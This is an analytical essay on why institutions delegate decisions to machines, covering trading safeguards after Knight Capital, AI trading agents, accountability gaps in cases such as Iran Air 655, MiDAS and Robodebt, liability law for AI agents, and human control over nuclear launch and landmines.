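Most of the trades stood because their prices were not extreme enough to be cancelled. For an incident involving so many companies, the rules adopted after 2010 let exchanges cancel only trades at least 30 per cent away from a reference price, and trades in just six companies' shares qualified. Knight had bought a little too high and sold a little too low millions of times, and its loss was around 7 per cent of the value of the positions it was left with.

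Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, refused to make an exception to the rules for Knight. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported that she saw no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's technology mistakes across the market. The people on the other side of Knight's trades had acted in good faith, often at prices close to normal. Knight's shareholders lost 70 per cent of their stake, a group of other firms rescued the company, and a competitor merged with it within a year.

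### Limits, kill switches and pauses

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most of its provisions had been in force for a year when Knight's program went wrong. Under the rule, a broker connected to an exchange must have controls that block an order before it is sent if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, or if it looks like an error because of its price, size or repetition. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them, as Knight's did in March 2012. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

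A rule that firms apply to themselves can fail without anyone noticing, so at an SEC meeting after the Knight incident, the industry proposed adding kill switches at the exchanges. These would cut off a member whose trading passed an agreed limit. Exchanges now offer them. A kill switch stops new orders but leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, and it may also block trades that would have reduced the risk. The limit has to be high enough that it doesn't cut off a busy but healthy firm.

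Exchanges also limit how far prices can move. They introduced pauses for the whole market in 1988, after American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day in October 1987. These pauses did not operate in May 2010 because the Dow fell by only about 10 per cent, and so late in the afternoon it would have taken a 20 per cent fall to trigger them. Within weeks the exchanges added circuit breakers for single shares, which paused trading for five minutes after a 10 per cent move. According to CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said in August 2012 that these breakers and the clearer cancellation rules had limited the effects of Knight's error. Since 2013, exchanges have also refused trades outside a moving band around the recent average price, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere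 for five minutes.

Trading pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, sharp falls at the opening triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. A fund that holds many shares is hard to value when some of them aren't trading, so some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. Exchanges have since changed how trading restarts after a pause.

### Whether reversibility came first

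Reversibility probably did not persuade people to automate trading, since most of the means of reversing mistakes came later. Market-wide trading pauses followed the crash of 1987, and single-share pauses, firmer cancellation rules and the market access rule followed the crash of 2010. By 2010, programs already did most of the trading. Firms had adopted them because they were faster and cheaper than people, and because a firm that held back would have lost money to its rivals.

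Exchanges could already cancel obvious errors before 2010, and firms had their own limits on losses. A wrong trade also costs money, which someone can in principle repay. This probably made automation easier to accept, since a firm could treat a faulty program as one more business risk. But it is a weaker condition than reversibility as people usually describe it, because nobody is obliged to repay the loss, as Knight's shareholders found.

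The later safeguards do more to explain why trading programs kept their authority. Millions of people saw the crash of 2010, and regulators could have slowed the market down so that people could approve orders again, but they added automatic limits instead. After the equally visible Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire. The responses probably differed because nobody had died in the market crash and because exchanges could build limits that worked while the programs kept running. A similar limit on a Patriot battery could not have brought back a pilot who had been killed.

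Reversibility was partly a reason people handed trading to machines and partly something they built so that machines could keep doing it. The caps and pauses belong almost entirely to the second kind. In trading, it took expensive accidents to produce these safeguards, so someone who wants to automate another function can't assume that similar ones will be in place from the start.

### War without a referee

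Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). In such a war, autonomous weapons on both sides react to each other so fast that a small clash grows before leaders can stop it. Markets were saved by a safeguard that he thinks war lacks, since regulators can suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that there is no good way to call a timeout in war.

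An exchange can pause trading because every order must pass through its computers and every member has accepted its rules. But when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares in May 2010, other exchanges carried on, which is why pauses now apply to all of them. Opposing armies share no system that could hold back both sides' weapons at once.

Some market safeguards, however, work without a referee. The market access rule makes each firm limit its own orders, and an army can likewise limit its own weapons by number, area and hours of operation. A drone restricted to one valley until noon can't start a fight elsewhere that evening. Such limits don't bind the enemy, and they may slow the side that adopts them. Similarly, no trading firm would have chosen a five-second pause while its rivals kept trading. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, asking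 how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines decide faster but badly.

Physical weapons are also much slower than orders to an exchange. Drones take minutes to reach a target, and launchers run out of missiles, so commanders would often have some chance to step in. Scharre himself expects machine-speed fighting along a whole front to be several decades away. Cyberattacks and jamming are more like trading, since both sides can act within milliseconds and repeat the action at almost no cost.

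Governments have made some arrangements for pausing. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules for avoiding incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. These help leaders stop a crisis from growing, but they work at the pace of human conversation and only if the other side answers. A ceasefire also cannot bring back the dead or restore wrecked ships. Scharre's warning therefore applies most strongly to exchanges between machines that could do serious damage before leaders could contact each other.

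### AI agents that trade

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps using tools, can read the news, form a plan and place orders itself. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the brokerage Public began offering such agents to ordinary investors on 31 March 2026, and its rival Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to their accounts on 27 May. Coinbase and SoFi followed in June.

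To limit losses, Robinhood relies mainly on capping the money an agent can trade with. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the agent can see all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in a separate one, with money the customer has put there. Customers can choose to approve each trade or let the agent trade without asking. Robinhood warns that agents may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, and its terms make the customer responsible for losses. The cap protects customers as long as the agent can't borrow or take on obligations larger than the balance.

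Exchanges are unlikely to undo an agent's mistakes. They cancel trades because the price was absurd, regardless of why the trader made them. If an agent misreads a news story and buys the wrong company's shares at the market price, the trade is valid.

American regulators have so far applied existing rules. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, listed AI agents acting without human approval among the risks in its 2026 oversight report. In a January post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, wrote that brokers were beginning to explore agents, including some that devise strategies and carry out trades. Ruppert reminded firms that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology they use.

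Some in the industry want less human approval. At a meeting held in March by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators, some participants asked the council to modernise what supervisors expect of a "human in the loop" for AI agents (FSOC, *AI Roundtable Readout*, 2026). Participants also argued that failing to adopt AI could itself threaten financial stability. In May the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they use, and that errors in widely adopted tools could spread alarmingly fast (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

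Seven members of Congress asked the SEC for more detail in a letter of 23 June (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked 13 questions, including whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes, and what liability AI developers bear. They wanted answers by 31 July, but none had arrived two weeks later, according to the blog elmerdata.ai.

They also asked about herding, in which agents trained on similar data make the same trades at the same time. A cap on each account does little to prevent this. If 100,000 customers each give an agent $1,000, the agents together control $100 million. That is a fortieth of the futures sale of May 2010, and selling that much stock across large companies would hardly move prices. But if the agents all tried to sell shares in one small company that normally trades $10 million a day, they could push its price down sharply while each stayed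 within its limit. The exchange's price bands would then be the main protection, and these work the same way whether the orders come from people, fixed programs or AI agents.

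## Accountability and who answers for errors

Knight Capital paid for its own program's mistakes, and under the market access rule its chief executive had certified the controls that failed. People harmed by other automated systems have often struggled to find anyone accountable to them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, most of them wrongly, and a court did not approve the final compensation until 2024.

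It isn't clear whether accountability gaps like this make institutions more or less willing to delegate. The answer depends partly on which of three similarly named problems is involved.

### Nobody to blame, nobody to sue, or the wrong person blamed

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for an error. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, so an operator who follows the manual has control and answers for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer answers. This division of responsibility fails for a machine that keeps learning after its sale, because its rules change in use and neither party can predict them. Matthias imagines a lift that learns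 an office tower's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the executive's delay need not be anybody's fault.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers aren't to blame if they warned of the risk or could not have foreseen the choice. The commander could not control the machine's decision, and punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

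Neither argument applies easily to Aegis, Patriot or Knight's program, which followed rules that people had written. Sparrow himself compares the autonomous weapons of his time to long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. Even with a learning machine, a company may know that the machine will make mistakes without being able to predict which ones. Matthias acknowledges that a manufacturer could be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

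In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". Victims could then hold someone to account, although it is less clear that a volunteer deserves punishment for an act nobody foresaw.

A more common gap is practical. Someone is at fault, but the victims can't hold them accountable. The law may grant immunity, or a lawsuit may cost more than the victims could recover. Some victims never learn that a machine made the decision.

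A third possibility is that the wrong person answers for the error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator has little control over what happens but takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In March 2018 a Volvo driven by Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. Prosecutors nevertheless charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

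The driver had been looking away from the road, so the blame had some basis, but Elish argues that it was incomplete. The Army board that recommended a reprimand over the last Patriot shootdown made a similar choice. Elish does not think operators are always blamed. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the manufacturer, because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong and the facts emerged slowly. Operators are more likely to be blamed after a sudden, well-publicised accident that a person seemingly could have prevented.

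### Two opposed arguments

One argument, which could be called the blame argument, predicts that accountability gaps slow delegation:

1. After a serious error, the public and the courts want someone to blame.
2. If a machine acted alone, it is harder to find a person who can convincingly take the blame.
3. The blame then falls on the institution and its leaders.
4. So leaders keep a person in the decision.

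The cost argument predicts the opposite:

1. An institution delegates a task when it expects to gain more than it will lose.
2. Many of the machine's errors harm outsiders.
3. If those outsiders cannot make the institution answer, it doesn't pay for the harm.
4. So it delegates more, and tolerates more errors, than it would if it had to pay.

The average harm per decision is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm an error does. Delegating decisions to a machine benefits everyone taken together only if the institution saves more than that on each decision, but it benefits the institution whenever the saving is greater than the share of the average harm it has to pay for. Suppose that automating a decision saves $50, that one decision in 20 is wrong, and that each wrong one does $5,000 of harm. The average harm is $250 per decision, five times the saving. If the institution pays for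 only a tenth of that harm, it pays $25 per decision and still comes out $25 ahead.

The blame argument is weakest in its last step, because leaders who want someone to blame need a person in the decision but don't need that person to have real control. A clerk who approves hundreds of cases a day can take the blame while the machine does nearly all the deciding. The fear of having nobody to blame may therefore produce only nominal supervision.

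### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew of the Vincennes mistook it for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

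The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) analysed the ship's recordings, which showed that Aegis had accurately tracked the aircraft as it climbed. The radar system had recorded only the identification code that civilian aircraft use. Early in the flight, a sailor had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground. His equipment had to be moved by hand to follow the airliner and was still pointed at the airport. In the last minute or so, another sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

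The investigators attributed this mistake to stress and expectation. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, adds a cause involving the computer. The captain, Will Rogers, asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then, the system had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending far away, over the Gulf of Oman. Both explanations may be partly right. The captain's large screens also could not show altitude as it changed, so he relied on what people told him.

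The commander of a nearby frigate, the Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't pass this on because he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, who had better radar, knew more.

Rogers gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner, with less than a minute for his final decision. Aegis did not choose the target, so the case is poor evidence about what happens when a machine acts alone, but it is good evidence about who answers when people and a machine make an error together.

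The public explanation focused on the crew. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported suspicions in Washington that officials had leaked the finding of human error to shield Aegis from criticism, and quoted a congressional aide who said, "The Navy has to protect the Aegis." This resembles a moral crumple zone, except that the crew escaped punishment. A senior general sent one officer a letter of censure, but the secretary of defence had it withdrawn. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, although he wanted better displays.

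The victims' relatives sued the government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The judges accepted that courts can hear such cases. But Congress has kept the government immune from claims over combat "during time of war", and the judges held that this covered an undeclared war. The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, but the court rejected the claims against them because neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people whom American forces target in combat.

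The judges gave three reasons for the combat exception. Fear of liability makes people careful, and Congress did not want troops to be too cautious in battle. War harms countless innocent people, so compensating only those harmed by negligence would make little sense. And few Americans would want to punish servicemen for acts meant to protect their own lives. They also said it made no difference whether the missiles were "smart" or dumb.

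The court ruled without having to decide whether anyone had been negligent or whether Aegis was badly designed. The ruling's protection for other contractors is less certain. According to *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, American courts disagree about how broadly the combat exception applies.

The families eventually received money because Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice. They needed a government to press their case, and it took more than seven years. Under a 1996 settlement, they shared $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not (Briscoe, *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*).

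The *Koohi* ruling can't explain why the Navy adopted Aegis, because Aegis was in service years earlier. Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the later limits on Patriot either, since American soldiers' families generally can't sue the government over deaths in service, and commanders already cared about aircrew on their own side.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency turned on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The system could look back six years. Institutions have a reason to hurry when they face missiles or jammers, but the agency had no such excuse, because a clerk could have spent a week on each case without putting anyone in danger.

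Michigan wanted to save money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors had criticised it for failing to collect fraud penalties. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reported that, as it brought in the new system, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

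A federal court that heard a later lawsuit, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, described the process:

1. The computer flagged a claim.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. It applied fixed rules to decide whether there had been fraud.
4. It issued a notice of its decision.
5. It began to collect the money, for instance by taking tax refunds or part of the person's wages.

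A person could carry out some of these steps, but the computer could also complete the whole sequence alone. Under its rules, failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023). Someone who had moved house could be found to have committed fraud because they missed a letter.

Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* (2019) describes a man whom MiDAS accused of receiving $4,300 too much. A 400 per cent penalty added $17,200, and interest brought the bill to about $22,000. MiDAS took more than $10,000 from his tax refunds. He learned of the accusation only when the first refund disappeared.

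The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent applies to findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A fuller review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of the accusations, or about 53,000, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Some of these people may still have been overpaid through honest mistakes, but the state no longer accused them of fraud.

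The agency's income from penalties and interest rose from $13.1 million in the 2010 financial year to $61.0 million in 2016, according to figures from the Michigan House of Representatives. Penalties on employers account for part of this, and the rise began before MiDAS, so the system's contribution is unclear. Still, the agency was collecting money from its errors while they continued, whereas the cost argument assumes only that it would avoid paying for them.

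The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, under criticism and with a state audit approaching. It announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017. The state resisted claims for the wider damage until Michigan's highest court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek compensation. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

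Many victims got nothing from that settlement. State law had given them six months to start a claim, so the settlement covered only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. Lawyers listed about 8,100 eligible people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, but Carr says about 3,000 were due to receive money. Some of the accused had already lost homes or gone bankrupt, which a refund could not reverse.

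### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016 its welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total, which the scheme divided evenly across the year.

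Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Robodebt averaged that income to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Before 2016, staff would usually have checked with the employer. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

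The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Some of them may have owed something, so there is no simple error rate to compare with Michigan's, but averaging alone gave the government no legal basis for demanding payment. Members of an administrative tribunal said so in individual cases in 2017. The government kept using the method and did not appeal these decisions, which would have tested the scheme in a higher court. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when a test case was about to reach a judge.

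Refunds and a class-action settlement followed in 2020. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had ignored or concealed doubts about the scheme's legality. In September 2025, nine years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Speed does not explain either scheme, and it is hard to call them harmless when they took money from people with little to spare. Both governments expected large savings, and most of those accused could not afford a lawyer. The responsibility gap was practical, and it let both schemes continue long after complaints began. It was not the kind Matthias describes, because people had written the rules and could have read them at any time.

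This supports the cost argument, but it should be read with some caution. We hear about failed benefit systems far more often than working ones, and some managers may have honestly believed that the computers were right. Later events also give the blame argument some support, since both governments restored human checks or gave up the method once the scandals became public. But blame came too late to prevent the delegation, and it became strong enough to reverse it only after victims had organised.

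### A maker that accepted the liability

Institutions can also delegate because someone has agreed in advance to answer for errors. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first medical system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

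Most family doctors can't read these photographs well enough to check the system's answer. If they were liable for its errors, they would have good reason to avoid it, or to send every patient to a specialist anyway. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, therefore accepted liability for wrong diagnoses when clinics use the product as intended, and took out malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should do the same.

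In the trial that led to its approval, the system detected about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had the disease, it would find 87, miss 13 and refer 90 people unnecessarily. If one missed patient in 100 won $200,000 in compensation, the average cost would be $26 per test, which the company could include in its price. Halving the missed cases would save the company $13 per test. The company has raised its own share of the harm, s in the earlier formula, towards 1, and so has a reason to reduce errors.

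The company's promise is much like Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, except that the company offers money and nobody has to stand trial. The promise does not cover a clinic that forgets to tell a patient about a referral, and no widely reported court case has tested it. Not every maker could afford to promise the same. This software does one narrow task, and its clinical trial measured how often it fails. A company can hardly estimate what errors will cost when a system does many different things in places where the company has never tested it.

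### Who is liable for an AI agent

The word "agent" can be confusing because in law an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, and an AI agent is neither a person nor a company. Courts and legislatures have generally treated it as a tool, so they look for a person or company to hold responsible.

The law is most settled for purchases. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. A customer whose AI agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10 will therefore often have to pay for them or rely on the shop's returns policy. The act lets individuals cancel some errors they make when dealing with a company's software, but it was not written for errors by the customer's own software. In 2024, a United Nations commission adopted a model law with an optional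 rule for such cases, under which the seller could not rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller should have known that. The model law takes effect only in countries that pass it into their own law.

Payment rules are less clear. American law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments, but if a customer gives an agent access to an account and the agent ignores a spending instruction, it is debatable whether the payment was unauthorised.

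A company can also be liable for what its software tells customers. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply just as well to an agent that promises a refund.

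Suppliers may be liable alongside the businesses that use their software. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed older applicants across the country to join the case. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

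Damage to strangers is the hardest case because strangers have no contract with anyone involved and usually have to prove carelessness. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. If they succeed, the victim bears the loss, which creates a legal version of the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

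The European Union is making some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or data used for work. The European Commission also proposed rules to help people prove fault in claims involving AI, but dropped them in 2025. If a supplier's AI agent wiped a small shop's stock records, the shop would still have to rely on its contract or prove that somebody had been careless.

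## Fast decisions kept by people and slow ones given away

Nearly all the functions examined so far are ones that people handed to machines, so they are a poor sample for finding out why people delegate. A factor explains delegation only if people delegated functions that have it more often than functions that lack it. Suppose eight of ten delegated functions are fast, and so are eight of ten functions that people kept. People then delegated half of the fast functions (8 of 16) and half of the slow ones (2 of 4), so speed made no difference, though it would look like the reason to someone who examined only the delegated functions.

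The cases that don't fit are therefore more useful. If people kept a function that has a driver, that driver isn't sufficient for delegation, and if they delegated a function that lacks it, the driver isn't necessary. One good example can establish either point, but it can't show how much a driver matters, because a driver can make people more willing to delegate without being sufficient or necessary.

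### Minutes to decide on nuclear launch

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. Suppose officers need 8 minutes to detect the launch, assess it and reach the president, and missile crews need another 7 to receive the order, check it and launch. The president then has 15 minutes to decide if the missile was launched from Russia, and none if it came from the submarine.

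The time pressure comes from launch on warning, the policy of firing a country's missiles before incoming ones can destroy them in their silos. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described a second pressure, the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, but safeguards against an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. Scharre thinks automation might help with both problems by giving leaders better information sooner, and he notes that nuclear forces already use automation in many places. But no government is publicly known to have let a machine make the launch decision.

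A Soviet false alarm shows what could go wrong. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch and then four more. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the reports because the system was new and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar operators told him they saw nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction, which investigators blamed on sunlight reflected off clouds.

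Scharre argues that an automated system would have done what its programmers had told it to, without checking whether the warning made sense. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that today's language models can reason about such context and that developers can train them to be cautious. This is a fair objection to treating every machine like the computers of 1983. But nobody could test such a model on real nuclear attacks, because no countries have ever fired nuclear missiles at each other. Petrov's part is also easy to exaggerate, since his job was to report and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to fire.

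Every warning of a large nuclear attack so far has been false, including American alarms in 1979, when someone loaded a training tape, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. This matches the top row of the Patriot table, where no real missiles arrive, so every engagement is a mistake.

The calculation used for a ship's gun also gives a very different answer for a nuclear launch. The gun destroys the missile that threatens the ship, but a nuclear launch doesn't stop warheads already on their way, so it saves lives only if it prevents later attacks. If a prompt launch against a real attack would save 1 million people, and a mistaken one would start a war that killed 100 million, launching is the better choice only if the chance of a real attack is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent, which is far higher than Petrov's even odds.

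Defenders of launch on warning reply that its main benefit is deterrence, because an enemy who expects an instant response is less likely to attack. But submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so a country that has them can deter an attack without deciding in minutes, and the time pressure is partly its own choice.

Leaders probably kept the decision to use nuclear weapons mainly because a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible. They may also have been unwilling to give up so much power, and automating a decision that almost never arises saves little work. When the need for speed led them to delegate, they often delegated to other people. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him.

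### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from Soviet veterans, notably the former missile officer Valery Yarynich, and from David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. By their account it worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
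2. Sensors looked for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military command still worked.
4. If it had detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers gave the order, special rockets would fly across the country and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles.

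Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version with no people in it and rejected it. If he is right, Perimeter was semi-autonomous at most, since officers had to take the last step. It is less clear how free they were to refuse. If they had orders to launch whenever the conditions were met, their supervision was close to nominal. Some Russian accounts also describe a fully automatic mode. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders can't verify what part people play in it today.

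Yarynich saw Perimeter as a way to avoid haste, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate after a real attack had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. It addressed the possibility that everyone with authority to decide would be dead, rather than the need to decide faster.

### What governments have put in writing

American law now contains a limited policy on this. Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 financial year, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that the use of AI should not compromise certain nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty and no procedure for checking compliance.

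It is also narrower than an amendment that Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed that July. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), would have required human involvement in every step critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Informing covers the warnings and advice that reach the president. The enacted wording would allow software to report an attack as certain and recommend a response, as long as people carried out the president's order. A Senate defence bill for 2027 would go further than the current law by banning the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation.

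The United States and China have addressed human control over nuclear launch only in statements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares this with a more general statement in the Chinese account of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, that AI must stay under human control. At that meeting the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and sees them as ways to build confidence rather than arms control. The official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention nuclear launch.

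Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes. The difference matters for weapons such as a ship's gun on automatic, which makes military decisions but hardly takes major military action.

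Bessent was speaking in a television interview. China's official summary of the talks had a single line on AI, which called for keeping it "always under human control" and did not mention military decisions (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Thorbecke calls what Bessent described the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. None of these remarks on AI mentions nuclear weapons, though launching them would surely count as a major military action.

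Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm decide a nuclear launch but have not formally committed to renouncing it. So people have kept this decision mostly through habit and national policy. Because the habit is much older than the statements governments have made since 2024, it is better evidence of what they want.

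### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire, whether that person is a soldier, a farmer or a child. Once armed, it needs no further human decision and can remain dangerous for decades. Mines are among the oldest fully autonomous weapons in the plain sense of the term, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes them.

Some soldiers objected from the start. In 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate troops under General Gabriel Rains buried shells that went off underfoot. Another Confederate general, James Longstreet, told Rains to stop because he didn't consider this a proper way to fight. The Confederate secretary of war compromised by allowing such shells to be used to defend a position or delay a pursuit, but not merely to kill.

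Armies kept using mines because they are cheap and can hold ground without soldiers. To watch a 10-kilometre front with a two-person post every 100 metres, in three shifts, an army needs 600 soldiers. It could instead lay 10,000 mines, one per metre. In the 1990s the United Nations estimated that a simple mine cost as little as $3, so the minefield would cost as little as $30,000, plus the labour of laying it. None of this is urgent, since troops may lay a minefield months before an enemy arrives, and a person watching it would often have time to see who was coming.

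By the same estimates, removing a mine costs $300 to $1,000, or $3 million to $10 million for that front. The army that laid the mines often doesn't pay for their removal, and it very rarely compensates the people they injure. This fits the argument that institutions delegate more when outsiders bear the consequences of errors.

A mine doesn't choose anything, so armies may have thought of it more as a fence than as a machine with authority to kill, which may well have made mines easier to accept. The effect on whoever steps on one is still the same, and the countries that later banned mines defined them by what sets them off.

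### The Ottawa treaty and the countries that left it

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not ban mines that a soldier sets off by hand, so the American Claymore is lawful under the treaty unless it is rigged to a tripwire. Since the explosive may be identical in both cases, the treaty in effect forbids delegating the decision to detonate.

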